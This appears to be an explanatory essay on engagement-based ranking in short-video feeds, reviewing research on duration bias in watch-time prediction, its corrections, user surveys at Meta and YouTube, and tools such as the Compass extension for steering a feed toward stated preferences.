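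Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep somebody watching when one short video would have answered her question. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement works almost as well as maximising value if no content is very moreish and all items are worth roughly the same.

The model applies in the same way to videos of any length. At p = 0.8, the user watches four items too many, which takes one minute with 15-second clips and forty minutes with ten-minute videos. For her to watch clips for ten minutes too long, p would have to be about 0.98. Short clips give the reflective part more opportunities to stop, so the theory is a reason to criticize them in particular only if something prevents people from using those opportunities.

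### Steering, habits and breaks

A user in this model can stay or leave, but she can't change the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who can change it. She decides deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long she stays with it. The platform learns from what she accepts and recommends whatever it predicts will hold her attention longest.

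Suppose that she watches illness videos for ten minutes once she starts, but watches recipes, which she values more, for only four. If she accepts every recommendation, the platform recommends illness videos. To make recipes the better choice for the platform, she has to accept illness videos less than 40% of the time (4/10), if she always accepts recipes. Each time she refuses, she misses something she would have mildly enjoyed, and the benefit comes later.

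Shirali finds that users who plan far enough ahead can train the feed to suit them, while those who don't end up with a feed that suits the platform. Users may need to plan very far ahead, especially because the platform's defaults also reflect users who prefer the tempting content. But a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click with no direct reward, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan. This is a theoretical argument for buttons like "Not interested", although it assumes that the platform makes the best possible use of the click.

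Both models leave out habit. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies economic models of addiction to large-scale data on short-video users and reports severe addictive patterns. Its simulations suggest that more varied recommendations would reduce these patterns. It also notes that a company could use the simulator for growth, by finding the point at which similar videos tire people and scheduling content to stay just short of it.

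Kleinberg and colleagues represent a suggested break as an item with little value and little moreishness, which gives the reflective part a chance to take over. If many people leave at that point, their feed was probably moreish. The bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied increased use instead. However, the recommender in that study could learn from people's reactions to the reminders, while Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a break doesn't change the platform's information. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the extra viewing made people better or worse off.

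### Forty records to one

Short clips can also gain from the way platforms measure interest. In ten minutes, a user can watch forty 15-second clips, which give the platform forty records of her behaviour, or one ten-minute video, which gives it one. Suppose that viewers finish 70% of such clips and 40% of such long videos, and that nobody replays anything.

| Measure | 15-second clip | Ten-minute video | Ranks higher |
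|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completion | 70% | 40% | Clip |
| Average seconds watched | At most 15 | At least 240 | Long video |

The direction of duration bias depends on the measure, so short clips do not always rank higher. A feed that ranked only by completion would put the clip first, but one that ranked only by seconds watched would put the long video first, because it has at least 16 times the clip's watch time.

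The forty records give the company more training examples and more chances to discover what the user likes. They aren't added together in the clip's ranking score, because a feed scores each post separately. Clips also leave more gaps for advertising. *DVR* (Zheng, Yi and colleagues, 2022) points out that apps such as TikTok place advertisements between videos, so longer videos don't bring in more advertising revenue.

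Zheng and colleagues found both directions of the bias in data from WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service. People watched more seconds of longer videos, but a smaller percentage of each one. The researchers then split the people who posted videos into two equal groups by average video length. When a model ranked videos by predicted watch time, the group with longer videos received over 80% of the recommendations.

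They also compared seven trained models with a crude rule that always recommended the longest videos. The rule scored 203 on their measure of total watch time, against 206 for the best model and 117 for a random order. The models only slightly reduced the number of recommendations that people abandoned within two seconds, from 3,850 with a random order to between 3,515 and 3,568. The models had evidently learned much more about video length than about people's tastes.

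The same drift appeared on a live service. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kuaishou showed its users more and more of the longer videos over 11 months because its system was optimised for watch time. These videos were long only by the standards of a short-video app, but the evidence from both services contradicts the idea that engagement ranking automatically favours the shortest clips.

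Short clips gain from replays. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, found that people replay short videos more often, and for a larger multiple of their length. They interpret this as a sign that the viewer wanted more than the video offered. But if an app repeats clips automatically, some of those replays may come from people who have put the phone down.

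### Comparing videos of similar length

The usual correction is to compare a watch with other watches of similar videos. Zheng and colleagues propose a measure called watch time gain:

watch time gain = (seconds watched − average for videos of that length) / standard deviation for videos of that length

Suppose a user finishes an eight-second joke, and people watch videos of that length for 7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Her gain is 0.5. She then leaves a ten-minute lecture after four minutes. People watch videos of that length for 90 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 75, so her gain is 2. The lecture therefore counts as the stronger sign of interest, although she watched less than half of it. In tests on two sets of past viewing data, Zheng and colleagues' corrected models improved on existing ones by over 30%.

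Zhan and colleagues instead divided videos into 30 groups by length and replaced each watch time with its percentile within the group. Their model predicts the percentile and converts it back into seconds. In a 24-hour live test on Kuaishou, in which each version of the feed went to more than 15 million people, this raised total watch time by 0.746% compared with predicting seconds directly. A typical improvement to the company's system adds about 0.1%. Kuaishou adopted the method.

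This result is good evidence that the predictions improved, but weak evidence that people saw more of what they wanted. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly. A longer video kept its advantage over a shorter one at the same percentile because the system still ranked videos by predicted seconds of watching.

Zhao and colleagues identified another problem. These corrections treat all finished videos of a given length as equally interesting. If two people finish a 30-second video, the platform records 30 seconds for both, even though one may have had enough and the other would have watched for another minute. In two datasets, people who finished longer videos were more likely to like or forward them than people who finished shorter ones, so finishing a short clip is weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one.

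They solve this by estimating how long the viewer would have watched if the video had been long enough. The platform can measure this directly when she leaves early, but when she finishes, it has only a minimum, the length of the video. The model estimates the remaining time with a method statisticians developed for survival times. Viewers finished between 17.5% and 45.5% of videos in the three datasets the researchers used. In the dataset with the highest share, the corrections by Zheng and Zhan ordered videos by watch time less accurately than an uncorrected model in two of three comparisons, while the new method did better in all three.

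Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their method could identify interesting videos, but they had no independent measure of interest. They counted a viewer as interested if she watched for more than a fixed length of time, or finished a video shorter than that. Every short clip that a viewer finished therefore counted as interesting, which is close to the assumption they had set out to correct.

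*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) compares each watch with other people's watches of the same video and with the user's own watches of videos of similar length. Staying therefore counts for more when the person leaves most videos early than when they finish nearly everything. In live tests, the combined method increased watch time by 0.32% and finished plays by 1.11%, and reduced skips by 0.86%, but these are all still measures of engagement. By the published formula, someone who finishes a clip also ranks at least as high as everyone who didn't replay it, however easy the clip was to finish.

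The model in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, which Google engineers tested on YouTube Shorts, uses more than watch time. One network predicts a baseline for responses such as finishing, liking and disliking from the video's length, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session. Another network uses everything the system knows about the user and the video to predict how far her responses will differ from that baseline.

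Suppose the baseline chance of finishing is 70% for a clip and 40% for a long video, while the full model predicts 75% and 60% for this user. She is more likely to finish the clip, but on the log-odds scale the model uses, the prediction for the long video exceeds its baseline by 0.81 and the prediction for the clip by only 0.25.

The model reduces what it learns to three numerical predictions: how much the user will watch, how actively she will respond, and whether her response will be positive or negative. The final score leaves out the second prediction because an active response may be a dislike.

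In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without worsening the other results the company monitors. This is the best evidence that such a correction can help viewers, since the measure was meant to capture something other than how much people watch. But the paper doesn't define the measure, so outsiders can't judge how closely it matches what viewers would choose on reflection. In tests on past data, the model predicted completion slightly better than the old system for videos longer than a minute and slightly worse for shorter ones. The engineers suggest that the old system had been exploiting the fact that short videos are easy to finish.

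A correction based on watch time alone can't remove the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. If people watch a frightening clip about illness for longer than other clips of the same length because they can't look away, the comparison raises its score. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume a rational viewer, who stops as soon as another second is no longer worth the effort, but a user with two minds often keeps watching. The YouTube model also learns from surveys and dislikes, which at least let users object, on reflection, to what they watched.

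### Watching without choosing

In his essay on TikTok for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that the app plays the next video automatically, so viewers don't consciously choose it. Swiping a video away is so quick that they hardly notice doing it. He concludes that videos appealing to people's "basest impulses" do relatively well on the app, because people will watch videos they wouldn't click on.

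This would explain why the many opportunities to stop might not help. When a clip ends in a swipe feed, the next one is already competing for the user's attention, so her choice about whether to continue isn't neutral. It also makes watching a clip weaker evidence that she would choose it on reflection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user would choose 20% of the available videos on reflection and that she behaves as follows.

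| | Watches a video she would choose | Watches a video she wouldn't choose | Chance that a video she watched is one she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site where she picks from a menu | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Swipe feed | 80% | 50% | 29% |

On the swipe feed, one watch raises the platform's estimate only from 20% to 29%, but more watches can partly make up for this. If she watched five clips on the same subject and each was independent evidence, the estimate for that subject would rise to 72%, about as high as after a single deliberate choice. She could watch several sets of five clips in the time she needs for one long video.

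But the clips aren't independent evidence if the same impulse makes a user finish all of them. If she can't resist illness clips, she will finish the fifth for the same reason as the first, and each one will strengthen the platform's wrong conclusion that she wants to see them. More data reduces random error but can't correct an error that every record shares.

A menu doesn't guarantee reflection either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' extension of their model to menus, having to choose interrupts the impulse from the previous video, but the previews can trigger a new one. If each of five thumbnails has a 20% chance of doing so, the user chooses on impulse 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). YouTube's early trouble with misleading thumbnails suggests that clicks have this weakness in practice. For feeds that start videos automatically, *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution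 Prediction* (2026) describes clicks as a misleading measure of satisfaction.

Narayanan's argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it. A researcher could do so with the tap-to-play version of TikTok that Monge Roffarello and De Luca used in their study of control. If people decline to start many of the kinds of video they finish in the ordinary feed, removing the choice probably changes what they watch. If they do start them, the missing choice matters less than he suggests.

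### How much watching still reveals

Behaviour is evidence of preference, even in a swipe feed. With the invented figures above, a skip lowers the chance that the user would have chosen the video from 20% to 9%. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. The experiment is a strong reason not to dismiss personalisation as manipulation, but it is weaker support for short-video feeds, because choosing from a ranked list takes more deliberation than letting a clip play.

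The theory also depends on whether a user's impulses or her considered preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues give no value to the pleasure of impulsive viewing. Suppose that in the earlier example each unwanted item gave the user half as much value as her alternative. At p = 0.8 the visit would be worth 2 instead of 0, and she would keep using the app until p reached about 0.89. If those items were worth as much as her alternative, moreishness would do her no harm. Someone exhausted after work may be right to prefer forty silly clips to the documentary she says she ought to watch. Viewing data can't show whether she is better off following her impulse or her ideal.

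Even if the reflective part is right, the platform still has to tell that part's wishes from the user's impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Under their formula, the answers could distinguish the two feeds in the first example, which both had an average session of five items.

| Items watched in a session | Average value, moreish feed (q = 0.5, p = 0.75) | Average value, satisfying feed (q = 0.8, p = 0) |
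|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 20 |

People get more out of longer sessions on the satisfying feed, but on the moreish feed the value peaks early and then falls below zero. Real answers would be harder to interpret, because people may watch for longer on days when they are bored or unhappy. Long sessions could then go with low satisfaction even if the feed wasn't the cause.

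A company could also track return visits. If a change lengthens sessions but reduces the number of visits, it has probably made the feed more moreish and less valuable. This test needs no survey, but it relies on the model's assumption that people know roughly what a visit is worth to them and stay away when it isn't worth the time. Someone with a strong habit may keep opening an app she would rather avoid, and her visits would then look like satisfaction.

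## Surveys and experiments on what users say they want

People sometimes engage with posts they don't like. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that posts attract more engagement as they get closer to breaking the site's rules, even from people who say afterwards that they disliked the posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* quotes him alongside similar findings, many from internal Facebook documents. Researchers have tested the claim independently by asking users to rate posts from their own feeds.

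### Tweets people engage with and tweets they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered the same questions about each tweet.

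For each tweet, participants answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They also rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they said whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and whether reading it had changed how they felt about each side.

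The table gives the difference between Twitter's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
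| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from Twitter's selection was angrier than a random new tweet about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets. Twitter's ranking made people feel more of all four emotions. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether a feed brings users back.

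Participants wanted the tweets Twitter selected slightly more than the newest ones, so the study doesn't support the general claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. The exception is political tweets. On the same bell-curve assumption, participants would prefer a random political tweet from Twitter's selection to a random one from the newest tweets only about 45% of the time.

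Ranking had a much larger effect on how many tweets people saw. In an experiment that Twitter began in 2016, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than those with the ranked feed. This may mean that the ranked feed kept people scrolling longer than they wanted, or that people were happy to read more tweets of about the same quality. Ratings of single tweets can't distinguish between these explanations.

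### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a ranking based on users' answers would have shown. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

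However, the new ranking was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers then broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, which greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side.

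These results come from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might welcome polite tweets from political opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so the study provides no evidence on how long people would have stayed or whether they would still have liked it after a month. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

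In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), an earlier study of Facebook, Agan, Davenport and colleagues argued that algorithms trained on quick, automatic behaviour copy the biases in that behaviour. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. On Twitter, by contrast, stated preferences favoured the reader's own political group. Milli and colleagues suggest that this political preference may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect wouldn't remove it.

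Later work on X compared feeds with people's general values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and preserving nature, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the ranking in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and a negative one means they tend to be opposed.

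Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation was −0.15 for the values that X's ranking made more prominent. People's own behaviour may explain this.

| Posts | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Made more prominent by X | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the participants | 0.25 | 0.22 |
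| Reposted by the participants | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the participants | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to disagree. A ranking formula that gives replies a high weight, as Twitter's did in 2023, would then show them more posts they disagree with. The explanation is plausible, but replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement. If that share holds for the 961 actions in the analysis, the results for replies are based on about 65 actions. The researchers call for an experiment to test the explanation. In a repeat of the study, the correlation between Republicans' values and the posts X promoted was slightly positive, while for Democrats it was again clearly negative.

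People's values are also an indirect measure of what they want in a feed, because someone can care deeply about nature and still open X for football.

### Time that people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied how much people use social media rather than which posts they see. In 2020 they ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. In one part, they paid people to reduce their social media use temporarily. The effects lasted after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. In the other part, they let people set limits on their own future screen time, and use fell substantially. The researchers took this as evidence of self-control problems, because people who expected to use their phones as much as they wanted to, and no more, would have little reason to set limits.

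Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes a day for somebody who spends an hour a day on it. The figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as on observed behaviour, but the drop in use when people could set limits is good evidence that many want to use social media less than they do.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the unwanted time is due to engagement ranking, because chronological feeds and messages from friends can also be habit-forming. The experiment took place in the year Meta added Reels to Instagram, so its estimate may not apply to today's short-video feeds.

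Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, which weakens the case for judging a feed by return visits.

### Survey answers in the ranking of Reels

Since asking every user about every video is impractical, a platform can survey a random sample and train a model to predict how other people would answer. The prediction then becomes one more term in the ranking score.

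In the earlier example with invented figures, a second clip about multiple sclerosis scored 0.62 and a pasta recipe 0.56. Suppose the platform predicts a 30% chance that the user would say the clip matches her interests, and a 70% chance that she would say so of the recipe. If the platform adds these predictions to the scores with a weight of 0.2, the clip's score rises to 0.68 and the recipe's to 0.70, so the recipe now ranks first.

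Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks some randomly chosen Facebook users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest classed a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that users said matched their interests, compared with 45.4% for the earlier rules.

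The new model is a small addition to Facebook's main ranking model. It takes the main model's predictions, such as the chance of a like, and learns which combinations predict a good survey answer. It can therefore learn when a long watch is weak evidence of interest. Videos with a high predicted survey score get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

Meta tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that a platform can increase stated interest and engagement together. It is weaker evidence that users were more satisfied overall, because Meta judged the feed by the same kind of survey answer it had trained the model to predict.

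Which question a company asks also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions on a large social media platform. The researchers collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. They then tested whether adding the answers to the platform's existing data about a user helped predict whether that user would return the next day.

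| Survey question | Accuracy of predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Does the video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning improved the predictions significantly. In a 14-day live test, ranking partly by predicted answers to that question increased visits per user by 0.03% and likes by 0.17%, and reduced presses on "Not interested" by 2.6%.

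However, this answer can reflect habit, just as return visits can. Answers to the "worth your time" question are closer to a reflective preference, but they didn't help predict who came back. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicts return visits would therefore choose the one less useful for learning what people want on reflection.

Surveys can also cover bad experiences. *USM* (2024) describes a model trained on answers to survey questions shown in users' For You feeds, including whether they liked a video and whether they found it inappropriate.

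### YouTube's surveys and the cost in viewing time

According to Fortune (2019), YouTube said it changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measures partly with viewer surveys. YouTube's help pages still list surveys among the signals it uses. The Shorts model in *Mend the Measurement Gap* also learns from surveys, but its test can't show how much they contributed to the rise in viewer enjoyment.

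Neither Meta trial includes a figure for time spent, so it is unclear whether users watched less. The best public evidence on this comes from changes that used measures of quality instead of survey answers. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than for users without the change.

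Facebook saw the same pattern in reverse when it removed some quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users. They saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active after two years. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that judged YouTube's change by watch time after two weeks might well have rejected it.

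Removing engagement ranking altogether reduces time spent much more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts those users saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual feeds used quality measures as well as predicted engagement, so a chronological feed is weak evidence about how a feed that ranks by what people want would perform.

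Companies choose which trials to publish, and the published ones mostly report success. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but that others weren't. Even large ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on users' general well-being, so showing people videos they rate more highly may not make them much happier with their lives.

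### Asking people while they scroll

Surveys of this kind help a company choose videos but don't help users work out what they want. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that does both. Users name subjects they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass turns each subject into a short list of the kinds of video it covers.

As the user then scrolls normally, Compass asks her when it is unclear whether a video fits one of these preferences, and adjusts the list. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest adding video games to the subjects she avoids. It also occasionally shows her summaries of what she has been watching.

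YouTube loads upcoming Shorts in advance, which gives the Compass extension time to check them. A language model describes each video from its title, other details and three still images. The extension compares the description with the user's preferences and removes videos on subjects she wants to avoid before she reaches them.

If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match a user's request, Compass tries to bring in more by searching for suitable videos, then playing and liking them in a background tab. YouTube receives this activity as ordinary signs of interest. If the feed doesn't change soon enough, Compass inserts matching videos itself.

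The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over ten days. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version that filtered unwanted videos but sent corrective signals only when the user created a preference or pressed a button on a separate page. Each person completed up to five half-hour sessions.

| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
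| Share of the feed matching requests for more | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People with Compass also felt more in control of their feeds. The variety of videos didn't differ significantly between the groups. One person with the manual version forgot it existed, which supports the idea that controls work better inside the feed than on a settings page.

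Inserted videos explain little of the difference. Compass inserted 107, or about 13 per person. If people watched one video every 30 seconds, those would make up about 4% of the videos in five sessions. The corrective signals probably mattered more, since Compass sent them in an average of 21.5 rounds per person, versus 5.9 for the manual version. But Compass users also revised their preferences far more often, and broadening a preference makes more videos count as matches.

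Compass had no significant advantage for subjects people wanted to avoid, perhaps because both versions filtered them. Its users also did not rate their time as significantly better spent. With so few participants, mostly recruited through personal connections, the study offers promising evidence that corrective signals can steer Shorts, but only weak support for the idea that this leaves people better off.

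### Reasons to doubt what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Someone may ask for documentaries because she would like to be the kind of person who watches them. If a platform followed that wish, she would like the idea of her feed but wouldn't use it.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's list of inferred interests, which users can edit. People who had requested at least one interest liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched a request, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each.

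This could be because some requests were aspirational, but there are other possible explanations. When a user adds a new interest, Instagram has little data on their behaviour to use and at first has to search by topic, so it may choose worse videos. A separate check found that about 13% of the videos shown for a request didn't match it. The matching videos may also have been shorter, and the comparison of viewing time doesn't adjust for length. In the Compass study, by contrast, people spent more time on the average matching video than on the average non-matching one.

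Adding interests changed what Instagram showed people. On the day they added them, people received a matching video for about 80% of their new interests on average. In a randomised experiment, turning off the mechanisms that act on these requests reduced the same-day share by 33.5 percentage points.

Platforms can also infer the wrong interests from behaviour. When 393 users checked the interests Instagram had inferred about them, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. For 41% of the interests they rejected, or about one in twenty of all those checked, they said they had viewed such content without being interested in it. Instagram normally requires at least three supporting actions before it lists an inferred interest, so this figure doesn't show how often a single view misleads the ranking system.

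Survey answers also depend on how the company words the question. Companies have received quite different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, most answers are usually 4 or 5. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* also recounts a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company can thus choose a question whose answers support a change it already wants to make.

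Few people answer the surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from people whose age, region and use of the platform are typical of those who rarely respond. The weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't record, such as whether somebody was bored or in a hurry.

Platforms also have to predict the answers they don't have, and the predictions are often poor. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is roughly linear, choosing posts by such a prediction achieves about a fifth of the improvement that choosing by the actual answers would. Milli and colleagues used actual answers, so the effect on a real platform would probably be much smaller.

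These objections are good reasons to use survey answers together with behaviour, as Meta and YouTube do, but none of them shows that watch time is a better guide.

### Satisfaction and the length of a video

There is little evidence on whether people regret short clips more than longer videos. The published results from Reels and Shorts don't give survey ratings by video length, so they can't show whether the feeds give short, distracting clips more weight than users would on reflection.

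The Shorts model in *Mend the Measurement Gap* estimates how much a person would watch, after correcting for length and other circumstances. The estimate was about the same for videos that people liked as for those they disliked, so even with the correction, watching is a poor indicator of whether someone enjoyed a Short. But the result applies to videos of all lengths and doesn't show that the shortest ones are the least satisfying.

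Meta could probably answer the question with data it already has. The surveys that Bakhshi and colleagues studied appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped. Meta also knows each video's length, so it could compare the share of "worth your time" answers for short and long videos on the same subject.

The comparison would also have to account for time. Suppose people call 50% of 15-second clips and 80% of two-minute videos worth their time. The longer videos have the higher rate, but in two minutes people could watch eight clips and find four worthwhile. To learn which they would prefer, researchers would have to ask them about the whole two minutes.
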